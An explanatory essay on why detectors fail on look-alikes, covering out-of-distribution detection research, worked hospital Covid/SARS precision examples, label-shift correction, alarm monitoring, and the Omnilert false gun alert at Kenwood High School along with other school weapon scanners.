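Out-of-distribution detection is meant to work without examples of look-alikes. A program scores how unusual each input is, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the detector declines to answer or sends the input to a person.

Feature-based methods use the feature values a network computes just before its final answer. A common one averages these values for each training category and measures how far a new input is from the nearest average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. Confidence-based methods use the final answer. The simplest takes the highest probability the network gives to any category and treats a low value as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

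Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that users want to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, but neither approach measures this. Feature-based methods measure whether the network's features are unusual, and confidence-based methods measure whether the network is unsure which label to choose. The network can give an unfamiliar input ordinary features and a confident label, because nothing in training required it to learn what sets that input apart.

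In one demonstration, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because separating cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs. The feature-based method had an AUC of 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

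Confidence can also be low for familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be correct. Confidence-based methods separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues then tested 14 networks on three sets of unfamiliar images. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and on average 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones passed too. Bigger networks did better. On the hardest set, ResNet-50 accepted 77% to 82% of the images, depending on how the researchers calculated confidence, while a much larger network trained on internet-scale data accepted 45% to 56%.

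Suppose Hospital B uses a filter that matches the average, passing 66.5% of Rule 1's alarms for SARS patients and 95% of its other alarms. Precision rises from 33% to 40%, and the hospital loses 24 correct alarms. Rule 2 loses about as many and reaches 72% precision. If SARS scans overlapped with Covid scans as completely as the dogs did with the cats, the filter would hardly improve precision.

### Why look-alikes are the worst case

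Researchers call unfamiliar inputs "near" if they resemble the familiar ones and "far" if they don't. Look-alikes are near by definition, and *DUO* (2026) explains that near inputs are difficult because they often share small-scale patterns and object-like structure with familiar images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a test in which the familiar images were CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. When 95% of those were accepted, so were 60% of the near inputs, which were photographs from the ten categories of CIFAR-10, and only 0.01% of the far inputs, which were handwritten digits.

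The paper reports a similar gap for ImageNet, where 70% of one near set passed but only 18% of one far set did. However, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the ImageNet sets were sorted into near and far by how hard they were to detect, so part of the gap comes from the sorting itself. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), most methods instead did better on the near inputs.

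*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduces a test set of 31,807 images from 637 new categories, chosen by hand to resemble ImageNet in style. On an older test set, the best of the newer methods beat the simple confidence method by 5.5 points of AUC. On the new set, no method beat it by even one point. The newer methods seem to respond strongly to changes in style. When the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the network still recognised it with 98% confidence, but two of the methods rated it as much less familiar than before. A school camera using such a method might decline to answer about a real gun that is unusually close, and raise an alarm for a clarinet at the normal distance.

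Some poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark's "unfamiliar" images included a category from training. Correcting this raised the AUC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this as an addition to Li and colleagues' argument, not a reply to it.

It may seem better to estimate how common an image like this was in training. But by Bayes' rule, the chance that an image x is a look-alike depends on

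p(x | look-alike) / p(x)

and a model of the training images supplies only the bottom of this fraction. The top depends on what look-alikes look like.

Theory also suggests that look-alikes are harder to reject than far inputs. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study methods that learn only from familiar examples. They prove that if the only guarantee is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, no method can learn to separate them in every case, however many examples it gets, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries. If a gap of known width separates the two, a method can succeed by accepting whatever lies within that distance of a familiar example and rejecting the rest. Far inputs may well leave such a gap, but for look-alikes it may be tiny or absent, and a smaller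 gap requires more examples.

Engineers can add a large collection of unfamiliar images to the training set and train the network to be unsure about them, a method called outlier exposure. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of unfamiliar images on most of their test sets but reduced the network's accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by more than 10%. Engineers can also add a category for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra category. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

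*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) reports more success. It placed artificial objects in street scenes and trained detectors to label them as unknown, and the detectors then found real road obstacles they had never seen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an extra category can work when the things it must catch have something in common with the training examples. A team that wants the category to catch clarinets should therefore include clarinets or similar instruments in its training examples, which amounts to hard-negative training.

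Out-of-distribution detection does catch distant inputs, as the result for handwritten digits shows, and it is improving on near ones. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) added one signal to 18 existing methods and improved all of them on the hardest near set, with each of seven networks. A hospital could reasonably use such a method to stop the Covid detector from reading a knee x-ray, but shouldn't rely on it to stop SARS scans without first measuring how many get through.

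### Adding a second sensor or test

A different kind of test can separate look-alikes even if their images are indistinguishable. Suppose Hospital B gives a laboratory test to every patient for whom Rule 1 raises an alarm, and keeps only the alarms that the test confirms. The test is positive for 95% of Covid patients and 1% of everyone else. About 451 of the 475 correct alarms remain, along with 9 false alarms for SARS patients and 1 for other patients. Precision is 98%, and the hospital misses 49 of its 500 Covid patients. Rule 2 alone would miss 50 and have a precision of 72%. The hospital runs 1,460 laboratory tests, compared with 10,000 if it tested everyone.

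This calculation assumes that the two tests make independent errors within each group, so a SARS patient misclassified as having Covid by Rule 1 is no more likely than any other SARS patient to be misclassified by the laboratory test. That is plausible if the laboratory test detects genetic material that only the Covid virus has, since the appearance of the lungs doesn't affect the result. It's much less plausible for two programs that read the same scan.

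Suppose Hospital B uses Rule 2 and adds another scan-reading program that also accepts 90% of Covid patients, 9% of SARS patients and 1% of everyone else. Staff act only if both raise an alarm. The table assumes that the two make errors independently on Covid patients and ordinary patients, and varies only how often they accept the same SARS patients.

| Share of the SARS patients accepted by Rule 2 that the other program also accepts | SARS patients accepted by both | Precision |
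|---|---|---|
| 9% (independent errors) | 8 | 98% |
| 50% | 45 | 90% |
| 100% (same errors) | 90 | 82% |

If both programs accept the same SARS patients, the second program removes none of those false alarms. Precision still rises from 72% to 82% because that program removes nearly all the false alarms for ordinary patients. In every row, the hospital misses 95 Covid patients instead of 50. The team should measure the second program on look-alikes that the first has already accepted, because its acceptance rate for look-alikes in general may be far lower than its rate for these.

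A second program can help even if it reads the same image, as long as it uses information the first ignores. Adding a separately trained program to check SAM 3's results closed nearly half the gap between SAM 3 and human performance. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) reports that a filter for factory inspection raised the F1 score from 46 to 78 on one dataset, but that an overly strict filter can discard real defects. A person who reviews alarms also looks at the same image, and may be fooled by the same look-alikes.

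The best second sensor for one look-alike may be useless for another. A metal detector would help distinguish a plastic toy gun from a real gun, but it would not help with a clarinet, which has metal keys.

### Restricting where people use the detector

Restricting where the classifier is used is the only remedy that doesn't require a way to tell look-alikes from targets. The hospital just needs to know where look-alikes are common.

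Switching Rule 1 off on the cancer ward raises its overall precision across the hospital from 72% to 82%. But Rule 1 then misses the 24 Covid patients it would have found there, so the hospital needs another way to look for Covid on the ward, such as a laboratory test for all 500 patients.

A hospital can also stop using Rule 1 once the share of SARS patients exceeds the break-even share (27 in 10,000 for a precision of 80%). If the problem is influenza, the hospital could restrict use by season. Software should enforce such limits where possible, for example by refusing scans from the cancer ward.

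### Which remedy suits which look-alike

| Remedy | Can it help if the input contains the difference? | Can it help if the input does not? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-negative training | Yes, for look-alikes similar to those in the training set | No, but corrected probabilities can adapt the answer to the place | Collecting and checking examples, and often some missed targets |
| Negative examples at the moment of use | Yes, if the detector already represents the difference | No | Slower processing, and lower scores for some targets |
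| Declining unfamiliar inputs | Sometimes, but least reliably for close look-alikes | No | No answer for some real targets |
| Second sensor or test | Yes, if it rejects look-alikes that the first accepts | Yes, if it measures something else | Extra tests, and more missed targets |
| Restricting use | Yes | Yes | No detection in the excluded places |

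## Watching a detector in use and handling its alarms

If a hospital uses Rule 1 only while SARS is rare, somebody has to notice when SARS stops being rare. The easiest thing to watch is the alarm rate, the share of all scans that cause an alarm, because a computer can count alarms without anyone checking which ones are correct.

Rule 1's alarm rate is 5.8% at Hospital A and 14.6% at Hospital B. If Hospital A scanned 200 patients a day and its patients suddenly became like Hospital B's, daily alarms would rise from about 12 to about 29, and staff would probably notice within days.

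### When the alarm rate does not move

Smaller changes are hard to see. Rule 1's precision at Hospital A falls to 80% when SARS patients reach 27 in 10,000, but the number of alarms in 10,000 scans rises only from 579 to 594. That rise is smaller than the standard deviation between random samples of that size, which is about 23. SARS patients would have to reach about 63 in 10,000 before the number of alarms was two standard deviations above normal, and by then precision would be 76%.

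A fall in targets can hide a much larger rise in look-alikes. Suppose a wave of Covid ends at Hospital A just as SARS arrives.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covid: patients / alarms | 500 / 475 | 100 / 95 |
| SARS: patients / alarms | 10 / 9 | 432 / 389 |
| All others: patients / alarms | 9,490 / 95 | 9,468 / 95 |
| Total alarms | 579 | 579 |
| Precision | 82% | 16% |

The alarm rate is the same in both columns, although five in six alarms are now false. A steady alarm rate is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. A rising rate shows that something has changed, but the cause could be more Covid, more SARS, a new scanner or a different sensitivity setting.

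### The trap in correcting for label shift

When the alarm rate rises, the hospital wants to know how many more patients have Covid. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a standard way to estimate the increase without labelling any new scans. In the paper's example, engineers train a pneumonia detector when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and months later it flags 5% of patients.

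They point out that nobody can work out the new rate of pneumonia without assuming something about how the patients have changed. Their assumption, called label shift, is that the share of each label changes but the images within each label stay alike. The detector's acceptance rate for each label then stays the same too. If t is the acceptance rate for targets, n the rate for all non-targets together, and T the share of targets,

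alarm rate = t × T + n × (1 − T)

which rearranges to

T = (alarm rate − n) / (t − n)

At Hospital A, t is 0.95 and n is 0.0109. Suppose Covid patients there fall from 500 to 50 in 10,000, and patients with neither disease replace them. The alarm rate drops to 1.56%, and the formula correctly gives a Covid share of 0.5%.

If the hospital's engineers use the same t and n at Hospital B, where the alarm rate is 14.6%, the formula gives a Covid share of 14.4%, but the true share is 5%. They would also calculate that Rule 1's precision had risen to 94%, when it is 33%.

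The formula fails because the mix of non-targets has changed, so n is 10.4% at Hospital B, not 1.1%.

Retraining the classifier on the estimate would make things worse. Lipton and colleagues do this by weighting each label by its estimated new share divided by its old share. Each Covid image would count 2.9 times as much as before and every other image 0.9 times as much, so the new detector would raise alarms more readily in a hospital where most alarms are already false.

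Separating SARS from the other non-targets gives an honest equation, but the alarm rate alone can't solve it. If L is the share of SARS patients, Rule 1's acceptance rates give

0.94 × T + 0.89 × L = alarm rate − 0.01

At Hospital B the right-hand side is 0.136. A Covid share of 5% with a SARS share of 10% would give this value, but so would 14.5% Covid with no SARS, or no Covid with 15.3% SARS.

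A classifier with separate outputs for Covid, SARS and neither supplies more equations, which let the method estimate all three shares. The method needs training scans from every group, so it cannot help with a look-alike that nobody has thought of. The classifier must also be able to tell the groups apart at least some of the time. If Covid and SARS scans are interchangeable, the equations have no single solution. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such groups, and the hospital could then estimate how many patients have one disease or the other.

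They also describe a way to test the assumption. The engineers reweight the old scans to match the estimated shares, then check whether the result resembles the new scans. If 14.4% of Hospital B's patients had Covid, about 95% of Rule 1's alarms there should show the extra sign that Rule 2 checks for. Only 43% do, so the estimate must be wrong. But a test that used only the features Rule 1 responds to would not reveal the error.

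Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) make the same assumption for medical images in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained networks for 30 tasks and tested them on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Adjusting the networks' probabilities to the new class proportions reduced the average penalty for their errors by 25%. Thresholds tuned on the old proportions did not work well on the new ones. Of 53 publications that had used the same data, only one mentioned any such adjustment.

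This is good evidence that hospitals should adjust for changes in how common a disease is. But Godau and colleagues made each new environment by changing how many images of each class it contained, so the mix within each class changed only by chance. They didn't test a case like Hospital B, where the non-targets themselves change, though they do call a further check on real data from the new environment indispensable.

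### Labelling a sample of alarms and non-alarms

The remedy is to find the correct answer for a random sample of cases. At Hospital B, staff could pick 100 of Rule 1's alarms at random and give those patients a laboratory test. About 33 would have Covid, giving a 95% confidence interval for precision of 25% to 43%, which rules out both the 82% measured at Hospital A and the 94% from the label-shift formula. Even 20 alarms would probably be enough, since 7 correct ones would give an interval of 18% to 57%.

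The staff should also record what caused each false alarm. They would find that about 62 of the 100 patients had SARS, so the hospital would learn which look-alike had arrived as well as how many alarms were wrong. A new disease would show up as a group of false alarms that fitted none of the existing categories.

Patients without an alarm need to be sampled too, because missed targets don't raise alarms. This sample has to be larger, since only 0.3% of Hospital B's non-alarms are Covid patients. A sample of 300 has about a 41% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its non-alarms are missed cases, which corresponds to a hit rate above roughly 85%. If the detector had begun to miss half its targets, about 3% of the non-alarms would be missed cases, and a sample of 300 would contain about nine of them instead of the usual one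 or so.

The two samples together also give the true share of patients with Covid. At Hospital B, 14.6% of patients set off an alarm, and 32.5% of them have Covid. Of the remaining 85.4%, 0.3% have it. In total, 5% of the hospital's patients have Covid.

The sample has to be random. If staff check only the alarms that a doctor questions, they will overestimate the error rate, and if they check only patients who later become very ill, they will underestimate it. They also have to decide how far back to look. A longer period gives a more precise but less current estimate, a trade-off that Lipton and colleagues also note for their method. A hospital that labels ten alarms a week needs ten weeks to collect 100, and a jump in SARS in the last two weeks would hardly alter the average. If the alarm rate jumps, the hospital should label a new batch at once.

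### False alarms per item screened

Reports about weapon detectors usually give the share of alarms that were false. That share can be high because weapons are rare or because look-alikes are common, and these causes need different responses.

Baltimore County's Omnilert system raised the false alarm at Kenwood High School described earlier. The Baltimore Banner reports that the state's inspector general for education counted thousands of alerts from the system since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required staff to contact the police. Accounts of a later lawsuit, such as WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, restate this as a finding that over 99% of alerts were false positives. But a correct alert might not require a call to the police, for example if the системa detected a police officer's own pistol. Most of the alerts were still probably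 false.

Dividing the number of false alarms by the number of items screened separates the causes. This rate hardly depends on how rare weapons are, because nearly everything screened is harmless.

| System | Screened | False alarms | False alarms per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv scanners, Baltimore City schools | 14,000 entries a day | About 4,200 a day | About 30 per 100 entries |
| Evolv scanners, New York subway trial, 2024 | 2,749 people | 118 | 4.3 per 100 people |
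| Omnilert cameras, Baltimore County schools | 9,500 cameras | About 12 a day | One per camera every two years |

The figure of 12 a day may be too high, because it comes from the students' lawyer in that lawsuit, quoted in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. Even so, the false-alarm rate per sighting is tiny. If each camera recorded only 100 people a day, there would be one false alarm for every 79,000 sightings. Precision is low in Baltimore County mainly because visible guns are so rare there.

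Baltimore City also has the other problem. About 30% of harmless entries set off an alert, so even if the scanners caught every weapon, about 23% of students would have to carry one before half the alerts were correct. Nearly all the alerts are for laptops and drink containers, so any improvement has to come from telling these items apart from weapons or having students hand them over separately.

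The subway trial falls between the two. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that police scanned passengers at 20 stations over 30 days and found no guns but 12 knives. The police wouldn't say whether the knives were illegal blades or permitted tools. Precision was 9% if all 12 count as weapons and zero if none do. At the subway's rate of false alarms, about 4% of passengers would need to carry a weapon for half the alarms to be right.

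The subway and the schools used the same make of scanner, but the schools had about seven times as many false alarms per person. This may be because students carry more laptops and metal bottles than subway passengers, or because the two places used different sensitivity settings. Walking the same 50 packed bags through a scanner in each place would show how much of the difference comes from the settings.

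But a low rate per item doesn't prove that a detector rejects look-alikes. Omnilert's rate could be low just because students seldom hold anything that resembles a gun. To find out, the district would have to count how often students hold such objects in front of a camera, or stage tests.

The same division helps a team track one detector over time. If precision falls but false alarms per item stay level, targets have become rarer. If false alarms per item rise, either look-alikes have become more common or somebody has changed the program, its setting or the cameras.

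Schools cannot tell from a log of alarms how many weapons got through. Scanners would find few weapons if they deterred students from bringing them, but also if they missed most of them. A Baltimore City official told a city committee that the scanners seem to deter students because they find so few weapons, CBS News reports. Because weapons are so rare, searching a random sample of the students who pass would reveal little, so the schools would do better to have staff carry test objects through the scanners.

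### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

At Kenwood, people caught the detector's mistake quickly, but the police came anyway. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was waiting with three friends for a lift home from football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert. |
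| 7.05 to 7.06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it. |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct. |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

According to the students' complaint, as International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* describes it, at least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no gun.

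According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's investigation, the alert went to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The principal received it as a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the separate text cancelling the alert. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

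Some of the doubt was also lost as the alarm was passed on. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, says that the principal wrote to the school's officer that the object might not be a weapon. The officers who arrived were looking for someone with a weapon.

The inspector general found no racial bias in the system, but the student's grandfather rejects that conclusion. The district said that staff had received training before the system went live, but it had no attendance records to prove it. The report recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same form. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the finding that the district loses control of the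 notifications once the police are involved.

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and police officers. The claims include unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence. The students want damages and a court order to stop the schools using the system until training and procedures improve. Their lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, but the district had said she didn't know about it. No court has ruled on the claims.

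At first, Omnilert said that its system had "operated as designed", and the superintendent said that the program is supposed to send an alert so that people can check it (CBS News, *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). After the students sued, Omnilert apologised for what had happened to them and told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district declined to comment on the lawsuit. It had already accepted the inspector general's recommendations and said that it had retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025. That month another Omnilert alert brought officers to Parkville High School, where they found no weapon (Hoodline, *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County*, 2025).

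I think "operated as designed" is accurate, but it also means the design was flawed. If nearly every alert is a false alarm, the students' safety depends on each cancellation reaching everyone who received the alert. At Kenwood the cancellation was a second message that a busy person could miss, and the link still opened the original image. A safer system would replace the image with a cancellation notice and let the police act only on alerts the safety office had confirmed.

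Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert but sends the alerts only to its security team. In a newspaper article reposted by FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch, the district's safety director says that principals aren't security experts and that the district has had no false positives. He may have meant that no false alert had led to a response. Two districts can compare their records only if they count false alarms in the same way.

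### What human reviewers catch

Omnilert's reviewers looked at the Kenwood image first and forwarded it. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* quotes a spokesperson who blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way the student held it, and said the object still looks like a gun to most people. The student, whom the police showed the image, said it looked like a bag of crisps, and the district's reviewers apparently agreed.

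The two groups may have had different standards. Omnilert says it forwards anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. That is reasonable if someone else will check the image before anything serious happens. But a principal who assumes the company's staff have confirmed a gun will treat the same message very differently.

According to the complaint, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, which a reader could easily mistake for a 90% chance of a gun. Suppose the rating was accurate on test images, half of which showed guns and half look-alikes. A 90% rating was then nine times as common among the gun images as among the look-alikes. If only one in 1,000 images of guns or look-alikes at a school shows a real gun, the chance that this one did was about 0.9%. Reviewers would learn more from the share of recent alerts that turned out to be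 correct.

Even careful reviewers let through many mistakes when there are enough alerts. Twelve false alerts a day come to 4,380 a year. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of them, the police will answer about 44 false alarms a year. If one real gun appears that year and the reviewers confirm it, about one police response in 45 will be to a real gun.

It's also hard to know whether reviewers are doing their job. In Baltimore County, someone who cancelled every alert without looking would have been right more than 99% of the time. The safety office could test reviewers by occasionally mixing in staged images of an actor with a replica gun, as long as the test alerts couldn't reach the police. The share of staged images that reviewers confirm would be their hit rate, and the share of false alerts they confirm would be their acceptance rate for look-alikes.

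The clarinet alarm that put a Florida school into lockdown apparently got past ZeroEyes's reviewers too, but outsiders can't easily tell how often that happens. Jacobs reports that the district wouldn't say how many alerts had been genuine or how often the program mistakes harmless objects for weapons. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. That total counts some look-alikes as successes, and precision can't be calculated from it without the number of false alarms.

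ZeroEyes also says that its analysts' screens stay blank until the program identifies a gun. The analysts can stop a false alarm, but they can't notice a gun that the program has missed.

Baltimore City's reviewers have an easier job than Kenwood's, despite the 4,200 alerts a day. The city's schools say that a person checks after an Evolv alert, and someone at the entrance can ask to see inside the bag. Like the laboratory test at Hospital B, this second test provides new information, whereas the Kenwood reviewers had only pictures from the camera that raised the alarm. At 30 seconds a bag, though, checking the alerts would take 35 hours of staff time every morning, or about 80 minutes at each of the 27 schools.

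### Imitation in response to a detector

The look-alikes so far are mostly accidental. Neither the people with SARS in the Rule 1 example nor the student eating crisps at Kenwood was trying to cause an error. But some people change what they do once they know that a detector is in use.

Some changes reduce the look-alike share. Baltimore County had warned families not to bring objects that resemble weapons to school, and students whose metal bottles hold them up every morning may switch to plastic ones. Others raise it, because people can gain from triggering the detector. If an alarm empties a building, someone who wants to avoid a test or cause trouble has a reason to set one off. Where a detector is used to grant something, such as entry or payment, people who don't qualify have a reason to resemble those who do.

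Deliberate imitation can raise both the share of look-alikes and the rate at which the detector accepts them. Suppose people try ten kinds of imitation equally often and the detector accepts only one kind, so it accepts 10% of imitations. If everyone then copies the kind that worked, it accepts all of them, although the detector hasn't changed. If imitations also grow from 0.1% to 1% of all items checked, the false alarms they cause rise from 1 to 100 per 10,000 items.

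Precision calculated from last year's acceptance rates would miss most of that rise, so staff labelling their sample of alarms should record apparent imitations separately from accidental look-alikes. They should also measure the acceptance rate for imitations again whenever a new kind appears. Retraining the detector on one kind of imitation may only push people towards another.

How staff respond to an alarm also affects what someone can gain by causing a false one. If they quietly check each alarm before doing anything else, a false one achieves little. Buyers need to know which look-alikes a detector accepts, but a public list would also help people who want to imitate the target. A supplier could publish acceptance rates for broad groups of look-alikes and give the details to buyers and independent testers in confidence.
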